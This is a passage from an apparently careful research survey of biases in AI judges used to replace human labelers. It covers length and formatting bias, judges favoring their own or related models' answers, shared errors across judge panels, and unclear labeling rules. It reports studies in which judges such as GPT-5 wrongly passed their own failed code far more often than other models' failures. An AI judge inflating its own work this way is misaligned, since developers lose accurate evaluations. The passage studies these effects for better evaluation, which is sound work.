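AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots, has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Its developers originally didn't control for length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. After the test became a public leaderboard, writing longer answers proved to be an easy way to raise a score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

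They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, the estimated chance that the model wins on a prompt is

σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψγ)

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term θ is the model's general strength against the baseline. ΔL is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. The number φ records how strongly length affects this model's results. The last term covers the prompt, with γ for its difficulty and ψ for how the model responds to difficulty. To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and averaged the result over all prompts.

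Their clearest case compares a version of GPT-4 with itself. Its ordinary answers were the baseline, so their win rate was 50 percent by definition. The model's win rate rose to 64.3 percent when the researchers told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise. After the correction, the detailed answers won 51.6 percent of the time and the concise ones 41.9 percent.

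Converting these rates to log-odds shows roughly how much the regression removed. The detailed answers' advantage fell from 0.59 (64.3 percent) to 0.06 (51.6 percent), so the regression attributed almost all of it to length. The concise answers' disadvantage shrank from −1.21 to −0.33. About a quarter of it remained, which may have been because those answers omitted something useful.

The regression doesn't separate padding from useful information, though. If longer answers win because they explain more, φ includes that benefit and the correction removes it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs every model to have given some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression extrapolates to estimate how the model would have done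 at equal length.

Correcting for length still seems to have brought the judge's rankings closer to people's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where users vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If length had affected the judge's choices as much as the voters', removing its effect from the judge's rankings should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that the GPT-4 judge favored longer answers more strongly than the voters did, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

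### Correlations near zero in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues reached a very different result in 2026. For each of the 21 judges they tested, the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was between 0.0004 and 0.0103. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, and they recommend that developers stop treating it as a leading concern under standard prompts for comparing two answers. However, they used only one prompt and warn that the problem may remain under others.

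Three of their judges also took both of the other tests, and two more took the padding test. The table shows the padding scores with a plain prompt.

| Judge | Padding test (Soumik) | Preference for longer answers beyond people's (*PRIMEAPE*) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 points | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 points | 0.0025 |
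| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | Not tested | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | Not tested | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 points | 0.0035 |

The conflicting results come from the same models, so better judges can't explain the conflict. Llama has the strongest preference for length of the judges in the table in both of the other tests, but the second-lowest correlation.

The way the software recorded the verdicts might explain the result. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. Suppose answer A is 100 words longer than answer B, and a judge always picks the longer answer. The software records a win for the first position when A comes first and a win for the second position when A comes second. If the length difference stays at +100 in both records, the two results cancel out. Over the whole dataset, a judge that chose only by length would then have a correlation of about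 zero.

The researchers could have avoided this by matching each verdict to the longer answer, or by reversing the sign of the length difference along with the order. Their paper doesn't mention either step.

The size of the correlations also suggests that the two runs cancel out. With 2,391 pairs, a judge with no preference would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in one direction or the other by chance. All 21 values are about half that or less. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent, but the values are still surprisingly small. If the two runs cancel out, only pairs whose verdict changed with the order contribute to the correlation. At a flip rate of 10 percent, close to the average on MT-Bench, the correlation would typically be about 0.006, which is the same order of magnitude as the reported values.

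Even a modest preference for longer answers should also have shown up in the correlations. A judge that picked the longer answer on 55 percent of pairs, about as often as WebGPT's labelers did, would have a correlation of about 0.10 if length were coded only as longer or shorter. That is ten times the highest reported value.

Soumik made a related mistake in an earlier version of his analysis. He recorded which position won, but the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. After he checked which answer was longer in each pair, he found that three of the five judges favored length. The paper's main claims still include a statement that all five preferred the shorter answer.

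Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, so someone could recalculate the correlations and settle the question. Until then, their figures are not good evidence that newer judges no longer have a length bias, nor are they evidence that the bias persists in the 2026 models, most of which were not included in either of the other tests.

### Formatting and tone

AI judges can also favor bold text, headings and bullet points. Soumik wrote 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one with this formatting and one in plain prose, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. On the same scale as the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favor of formatting, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

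Soumik and a second annotator then judged 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90 percent, Claude 83 percent, Llama 73 percent and GPT-4o 53 percent. The human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is precise enough to show that both Gemini models and Claude amplified a weak human preference, but not to be sure that Llama did. GPT-4o was close to the annotators.

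Those two people are a weak baseline because they agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs, about what chance would produce, and a larger group might like formatting more for some topics. The judges' preference for formatting was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where lists and headings can make an answer easier to follow. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favored plain prose. Reasoning step by step reduced Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging or telling the judge to ignore them. Removing them makes sense when the written rules cover only content, but it discards relevant information when users will see the formatted text.

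There is less evidence on tone. *PRIMEAPE* compared people's and AI judges' choices of which answer sounded more human. In English, people's choices split almost evenly between longer and shorter answers, while the judges chose the longer one about 64 percent of the time. Because the human split was so even, ties can't explain the gap. The judges therefore appear to associate length with natural tone, which these annotators didn't do.

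The available comparisons don't show whether AI judges and people differ in their preferences for other aspects of tone. Hosking and colleagues found that people prefer assertive answers, but did not run an AI judge on the same pairs. Huang and colleagues gave people and judges the same rule against flattery, but agreement rates alone can't show whether the judges tolerated more or less flattery than people did.

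Judges may disagree about tone more because they value different qualities than because they perceive the answers differently. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges which of two answers was better overall, and separately which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail or empathy. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that pairs of judges agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons even when they chose different winners. In a small human study, seven people agreed on attributes 92.8 percent of the time but on the better answer only 57.6 percent of the time. The cases in that study were selected mostly because AI judges had disagreed on them.

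### Setting how much length and style should count

Cao and colleagues used this separation to adjust judges without retraining them. For each pair, the judge compares the two answers on one attribute at a time. A regression fitted to reference labels then sets each attribute's weight in the final choice. This raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 4.0 points after excluding one dataset whose clear style differences made its labels easy to predict.

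A developer could use the same method to measure what changed when the judge replaced people, running the regression once on human labels and once on the judge's choices, with the same attribute comparisons. If wordiness had a weight of 0.2 for people and 0.5 for the judge, the judge would have amplified the preference, even after accounting for correctness and detail. The developer could then lower the weight, or set it to zero if the written rules say that length doesn't matter.

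Using all 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair, though Cao and colleagues also got gains from only six attributes, which take 12. A more serious limitation is that a regression trained on human labels learns the labelers' preference for padding along with their preference for useful detail. To correct for padding, the developer still needs some pairs in which the extra words add nothing, labeled by people who had time to read both answers.

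## Testing for self-preference and shared errors

Human labelers rarely have to compare their own writing with someone else's. AI judges often do, because a company that trains an assistant may use the same model, or a close relative, as the judge. If that judge rates its own answers better than they deserve, replacing the labelers has introduced a new failure. (InstructGPT's labelers came closest to this position. They also wrote example answers for the model to imitate, so they may have favored answers that resembled their own.)

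Self-preference matters most when a judge compares answers from different sources. In a common form of RLAIF, the same assistant writes both answers, so a preference for that assistant gives neither an advantage. The risk is greater when a developer collects answers from several models, mixes in human writing, or compares a finished assistant with a rival. It also arises when a judge grades one answer at a time, because a judge that is lenient toward its own answers can pass some that should fail.

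### Recognizing and favoring its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) first linked self-preference to self-recognition, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate question, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time.

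The researchers could tell without human ratings that all three models favored their own summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.70 against GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged them the same way, it would give its own summaries 0.30, and the two figures would add up to 1. In the experiment, they added up to more than 1 for every pair of models. But this could also happen if the models had different criteria for a good summary. If GPT-4 writes dense summaries and rates such summaries highly, it will prefer its own whether or not it recognizes them.

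To test whether self-recognition affects self-preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both did so more than 90 percent of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with their self-recognition. In another test, the researchers labeled the summaries with their authors' names and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled with their own name. On the other collection, the swap made no clear difference.

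Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Position bias also made the measurements noisy. Reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's choice on 25 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58 percent and Llama 2's on 89 percent.

### Better answers or a biased judge

A strong model may favor its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check every answer. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

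Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 percent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 percent of the time.

Both figures can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge wrote the correct answer in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and the wrong one in 40. It chooses its own answer in 912 of the pairs where it was right and 34 of the pairs where it was wrong. Of these 946 choices, 96 percent are correct, but the judge still chose its own answer in 85 percent of the pairs where it was wrong, which a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would miss.

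Those endorsements may have little to do with authorship. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to grade answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adds a control for this, which replaces the judge's wrong answer to a question with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer just as strongly, authorship made no difference.

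On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answers to a correct alternative with an average probability of 65 percent, compared with about 42 percent for another model's wrong answers. At most 23 points of that preference could therefore come from self-preference. When GPT-4 judged news summaries like those in the 2024 experiment, it favored other models' inferior summaries more than its own inferior ones. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

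Judges varied widely around that average. About half of the measured bias remained for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended requests, and none remained for several smaller models. The control may also remove too much, because most of the tested models came from three families and some of the replacement answers may have come from the judge's own family. The subtraction would then also remove any preference for that family.

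Newer models also differ in whether they rate their own answers higher or lower than other models' answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw scores from ten judges. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. These gaps aren't adjusted for differences in answer quality, and the paper concludes that the apparent self-preference disappears once they are.

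The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favors its own writing, the developer can replace it with an unrelated judge of similar ability. If the judge can't solve the problem, the developer needs a more capable judge or a way to check the answer. Having the judge reason before its verdict is a less dependable fix. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the results were inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference with reasoning.

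### Criteria that a program can check

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether precise rules prevent self-preference. Twelve models answered the same prompts and then judged all the answers, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. The researchers used two kinds of criteria that a program can verify. Some were instructions such as "no commas", from a set of 541 prompts. The others were 5,685 software tests for 177 programming problems. For each test, the judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass.

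For each judge, they looked only at criteria that an answer had really failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They then calculated an overestimation ratio:

share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that passes 30 percent of both is more lenient, but its ratio is 1 because it doesn't favor its own answers. In a small sample, a difference between the two rates could be due to chance. With 200 failures in each group, the five-point gap between 15 and 10 percent has a margin of error of more than six points. With 900 in each group, the margin is about three points.

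The table shows nine of the twelve judges. "Passed" means wrongly passed.

| Judge | Coding accuracy | Own coding failures passed | Unrelated models' coding failures passed | Ratio, coding | Ratio, instructions | Ratio, medical chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
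| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and had by far the highest ratio. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly judged 128 of those failures to be passes. At the rate it made this mistake for unrelated models, the number would have been about six. But GPT-5 gave nearly 70,000 verdicts in total, so those 128 mistakes lowered its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

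GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. Claude Haiku passed the same share of its own failures, 38 percent, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it also passed 22 percent of unrelated models' failures. A developer should look at both percentages as well as the ratio. GPT-5 would be the best judge in the table for comparing two models unrelated to it, but its 97 percent accuracy overstates how well it would judge its own code against a rival's.

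GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot than other models'. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5's program and a rival's had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, so difficulty probably explains part but not all of the effect. Two programs can still fail the same test in different ways, one obvious and one subtle. GPT-5 may also have misread a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

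The published range for the ratio of 20, from 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if each test were independent evidence. The problems had about 32 tests each, so a single misunderstanding might account for dozens of wrong verdicts, and 337 failures could come from as few as ten or so broken programs.

Some judges were stricter with their own outputs than with other models' outputs. On medical chats, the ratios were 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku, all clearly below 1. On coding, the ratios of 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B and 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B are compatible with no preference. On simple instructions, most judges' ratios were close to 1. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.47, but this is weak evidence of self-preference because it rests on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures.

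Precise criteria therefore don't guarantee a neutral judge, though grading each answer separately helped. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly. They tested direct comparison only on the instruction prompts and without GPT-5 or the Claude models, but it is how most preference labels are made. Judges also seemed to recognize their own code. For nine open-weight judges, the combined ratio was 1.88 on programs they identified as their own and 0.72 on their own programs that they failed to identify.

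### What it does to scores

Most real guidelines are harder to check than "no commas", so Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, some about matters such as tone. They had no correct verdicts for the criteria, so they used the majority vote of five AI judges from different companies as the reference.

For each judge, they measured the difference between its score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency or strictness. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of almost 11 points and gave GPT-5 a penalty of 12.5. Shifts that large could easily change a ranking, but GPT-5's figure is more relevant because Gemma 3 4B agreed least with the reference and few developers would choose it as a judge.

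GPT-5 isn't always wrong when it departs from the reference, because its score may reflect merits that the five judges missed. The reference could also hide bias, since one of the five was GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. Without that model in the reference, GPT-5's overestimation ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The extra leniency toward a judge's own answers was strongest on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health.

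When a judge replaces people, a developer may also need it to compare AI answers with human writing. In the 2024 experiment, all three models favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, though some of those human summaries may have been worse. On professional tasks, people's work may still be better. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. If a judge favored its own output over an employee's on tasks like these, training on its choices could teach an assistant to avoid the better answer.

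### Relatives and former students

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough to avoid skewed results if the two models are related. On the coding tests, GPT-5 passed GPT-oss-120B's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failures about 9 times as often as those of unrelated models, and its own about 6 times as often. Recognizing its own work can't explain why GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failures more often than its own. Shared misunderstandings or the subtlety of GPT-5's errors may have contributed.

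In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference across four families of open-weight models, with no judge rating its own answers. They compared a judge's support for its own family's answers with the other judges' support for the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1 percent, so Yi's answers gained 7.6 points from having a related judge. Checking only whether a judge chooses its own family more often than others can miss this, since 49.7 percent can seem neutral. Under that check, a strong family will look biased and a weak one will look fair.

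Measured this way, the gain was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and 8.4 for Gemma. Adding people's judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. The true gain may be larger, because these judges reversed 55 percent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted each reversal as a tie. All four families date from 2024, so the figures may not describe today's judges.

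Familiar wording seems to explain much of this preference. On average, a judge gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave each token in an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61 percent. If judges favor predictable text, the bias could affect training even when one assistant writes both answers, because the judge would tend to choose the one that sounds more like its own writing.

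Models can also become related through their training data. Pombal and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues, who found that judges can favor models trained on text the judge generated, which they call preference leakage. Developers now often train assistants on example answers written by other models, so one company's assistant may have learned its style from another company's model. If that model later judges the assistant, it may favor the assistant even though different companies made them. Whoever selects the judge needs a record of which models wrote the assistant's training examples, including any in datasets that the developer bought or downloaded.

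A developer can test for all three kinds of preference on the same pairs. The pairs should include answers from the judge's own model, from a related model or one trained on the judge's text, and from unrelated models. The candidate judge, people, and at least two unrelated judges then label the pairs under the same rules. If the candidate judge prefers its own model's answers 60 percent of the time, while people prefer them 50 percent of the time and the unrelated judges 52 percent, it probably favors them by 8 to 10 points. Comparing it only with people would make this less certain, because AI judges may all favor something about those answers that people don't.

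### Independent votes and repeated ones

Three people who are each right 75 percent of the time can do better together. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

so a majority vote raises accuracy from 75 to 84 percent. Asking one highly repeatable AI judge three times gains little by comparison.

Several different judges fall somewhere in between. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is

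n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. When r is 0, one judge's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it too, and three judges count as three votes. When r is 1 they always err on the same items and count as one. If r is 0.9, as it might be for repeated runs of one judge, three runs are worth 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07 votes.

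Suppose two judges each get 30 of 100 items wrong. They would both be wrong on about 9 items if their errors were independent, and on about 17 if their errors had a correlation of 0.39.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families. Nine judges with that correlation amount to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on choices between two explanations, and on preference pairs from RewardBench, with 1,000 items each time.

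| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference pairs (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Adding more judges would not help much. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size provides less than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, effective votes, and the first five judges already provide 1.96. Rewording the prompt barely changed the result, and having the judges reason first made their errors slightly more similar. Weighting the judges by accuracy did little better than counting their votes equally.

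All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9 percent of those labels were wrong. If a developer accepted unanimous labels and sent only the rest to people, nobody would review those mistakes.

Some of this correlation may come from the reference labels. If a label in RewardBench is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. On the sentence pairs, the judges may apply a strict definition of "contradict" while most people use a looser one. But the judges still shared errors on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and the number of effective votes on those items was 2.67.

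People share mistakes too, but probably fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these tasks, about twice what the nine judges are worth. But the comparison favors people because the human majority defined the correct answer. The estimate also draws labels at random from the pool instead of following individual labelers. The comparison suggests that AI judges amplify shared errors but doesn't show by how much.

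### Mixed panels as a remedy

A panel can dilute a judge's preference for its own answers because the other members don't share that preference. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 38 percent of its own failed answers, and two unrelated judges each independently pass 10 percent of them. A majority of the three would pass about 8 percent. If all three judges pass 10 percent of other models' failed answers, the majority would pass about 3 percent of those. The panel still favors the first judge's answers, but it wrongly passes far fewer of them than that judge would alone.

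Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern with a panel of five judges from different families. On coding, GPT-5 judging alone was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. When the panel voted, that ratio fell to about 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On simple instructions, none of the reductions was large enough to rule out chance. Four of the panel's five votes came from other companies' models, so GPT-5's ratio of 4 is a further sign that its failures were hard to spot.

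Pombal and colleagues compared 2,497 possible panels and found that the members' accuracy mattered much more than the number of families they came from. Kohli reached a similar conclusion about shared errors. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

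A panel can still be worthwhile for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, because it protects against choosing a poor one. On the MNLI sentence pairs, the nine judges averaged 67.5 percent accuracy, while their majority vote reached 72.0 percent and matched the best judge. Identifying that judge required correct labels, but a developer with a few hundred reliable ones may do just as well by testing the candidates and using the winner. That also costs far less than paying for nine verdicts on every pair.

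Majority voting doesn't correct preferences that most judges on a panel share. Four of the five judges in Soumik's formatting test chose the formatted version more often than people did, so a majority vote among them would keep that bias and make it look like a consensus. The choice of judges can also decide close comparisons. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5 percent of outcomes, relative to a panel with equal representation.

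For self-preference, a simpler rule is to exclude any judge related to either answer's author. The developer should apply this rule before looking at the results, because choosing judges afterward would let it make a preferred model win. The rule has a drawback when the company's own model is the most capable judge available. That model's verdicts can still help on pairs where both answers come from unrelated models, as GPT-5's verdicts would have on code.

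To measure shared errors, a developer can run the candidate judges on about 200 items with reliable labels, mark each verdict right or wrong, and calculate the error correlation for every pair of judges. In Kohli's data, the estimated number of effective votes stabilized at about that sample size. The same calculation can include human labelers. Suppose three AI judges have an average error correlation of 0.5, which gives them 1.5 effective votes. Replacing one of them with a person whose errors correlate only 0.1 with those of the other two lowers the average correlation to 0.23 and raises the total to about 2 effective votes. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would achieve this in practice.

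## What happens when a written rule is unclear

When a written rule is unclear, raters can disagree without either making a mistake. One of DeepMind's rules for Sparrow was "Do not offer financial advice." Suppose a user asks whether to pay off a credit card or start saving, and the assistant replies that card debt usually costs more in interest than savings earn. One careful labeler might call this financial advice, and another might call it general information. Both labels are consistent with the rule because it doesn't specify what counts as advice.

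When a written rule is unclear, a human labeler can ask what it means, but an AI judge that has to output "yes" or "no" will still give one of those answers.

### How labelers' questions and disagreements changed the rules

InstructGPT's labelers could ask about unclear instructions in their chat room, and Stiennon and colleagues discussed their own disagreements before writing instructions for others. Written comments can also help by showing that two people made opposite choices because they read the rule differently. Without the comments, the disagreement would look like an error.

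*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes a standard procedure for handling unclear rules in projects that build labeled text collections for research. Several people label the same documents in a pilot round, and the organizers measure agreement and revise the guidelines where the labels differed. Anyone who joins later first labels a few documents that already have approved answers. If the newcomer does badly, the organizers retrain that person or, preferably, rewrite the guideline.

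Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, argue that if new annotators need training, the guidelines must be missing something. They studied a collection of medical abstracts in which people had marked every mention of a disease. The annotators counted "tumor" as a disease because the project's medical vocabulary classifies it as one. GPT-4o, working from the guidelines, often got the word wrong. Decisions that trained annotators remember have to be written into the model's prompt.

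Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared guidelines written in one attempt with guidelines revised over several rounds. On six text-classification tasks, the revised guidelines raised agreement between AI and human labels, measured by kappa, by 0.1 to 0.5. A gain of 0.5 could turn a useless labeler into a good one. Some of an AI judge's accuracy may therefore come from people who found the gaps in its rules before it was used.

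Nobody knows how often labelers on preference projects had the authority or the time to object. The published accounts mention channels for questions, but they don't report how many questions labelers asked, what changed as a result, or how many labelers stayed silent. Labelers probably never raised many of the unclear cases. Anthropic's early crowdworkers had few written rules to question, and OpenAI's labelers filled gaps with their own preferences. When a project bought only one label per comparison, there was no second label to show that someone else might read the rule differently. Pay may also matter, since labelers paid per item lose money when they stop to ask.

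The AI judge therefore replaced people who reported some unclear rules and quietly settled others.

### Unclear requests and differences of taste

People can disagree about a pair of answers for reasons other than an unclear rule. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgments. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. People preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

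They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes. One pair could have several, and the table shows the most common.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
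| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

Rewriting the labeling rules may not help when the user's prompt is unclear. One user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the assistant introduced itself as a server, and in the other, it displayed a server's command prompt. Both are reasonable, and the assistant could have asked which the user wanted.

Differences of taste are harder to remove. When a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A rule favoring short answers would make the labels more consistent, but they would no longer reflect the preferences of people who wanted more detail. Disagreements about refusals are more like those caused by an unclear rule, because a company usually wants one policy on how its assistant declines requests. If the written rules don't include that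 policy, labelers have to supply their own.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect labelers' individual preferences and few come from errors. In the summarization project, by contrast, much of the disagreement was probably random error. Both findings could be right, because judging summaries of a fixed post depends less on taste than judging answers to an open-ended request. But the classification may overstate the role of taste. Two answers almost always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a cause of disagreement will find one even when a labeler clicked carelessly.

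The researchers also ran an AI judge on pairs from both collections, using a prompt from a popular chatbot test that allows ties. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

| How people had judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred different answers | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred different answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

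The judge named a winner less often when people considered two answers tied, so it could detect when answers were similar in quality. But when people strongly disagreed about which answer was better, it named a winner at least as often as when they agreed. Someone reading its verdicts could not tell that people had disagreed about those pairs.

Its choices also favored compliance. On divided MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. In another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found 21 requests on which people would probably disagree about whether to comply, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. In five of six cases, it also ruled against an answer that asked what an unclear request meant. If a company wants its assistant to ask questions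 or refuse when in doubt, these judges would favor the opposite, although nobody chose that policy.

### What a forced verdict hides

Rules that are clear individually can be unclear when applied together. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three situations. If every principle favors the same answer, the label follows from the principles. If principles conflict, or if none of them favors either answer, the label depends on the discretion of whoever gives it.

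A rubric that lists criteria without weights can fail to determine which answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four criteria, in which a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words. A passes two of the criteria and B passes the other two. If A's two criteria have a weight of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

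To test whether judges respect this limit, the researchers gave six open-weight models only a list showing which answer was better on each of five criteria, without the answers themselves. The models could pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they had to reply that the case was undetermined, and they were told not to decide by majority.

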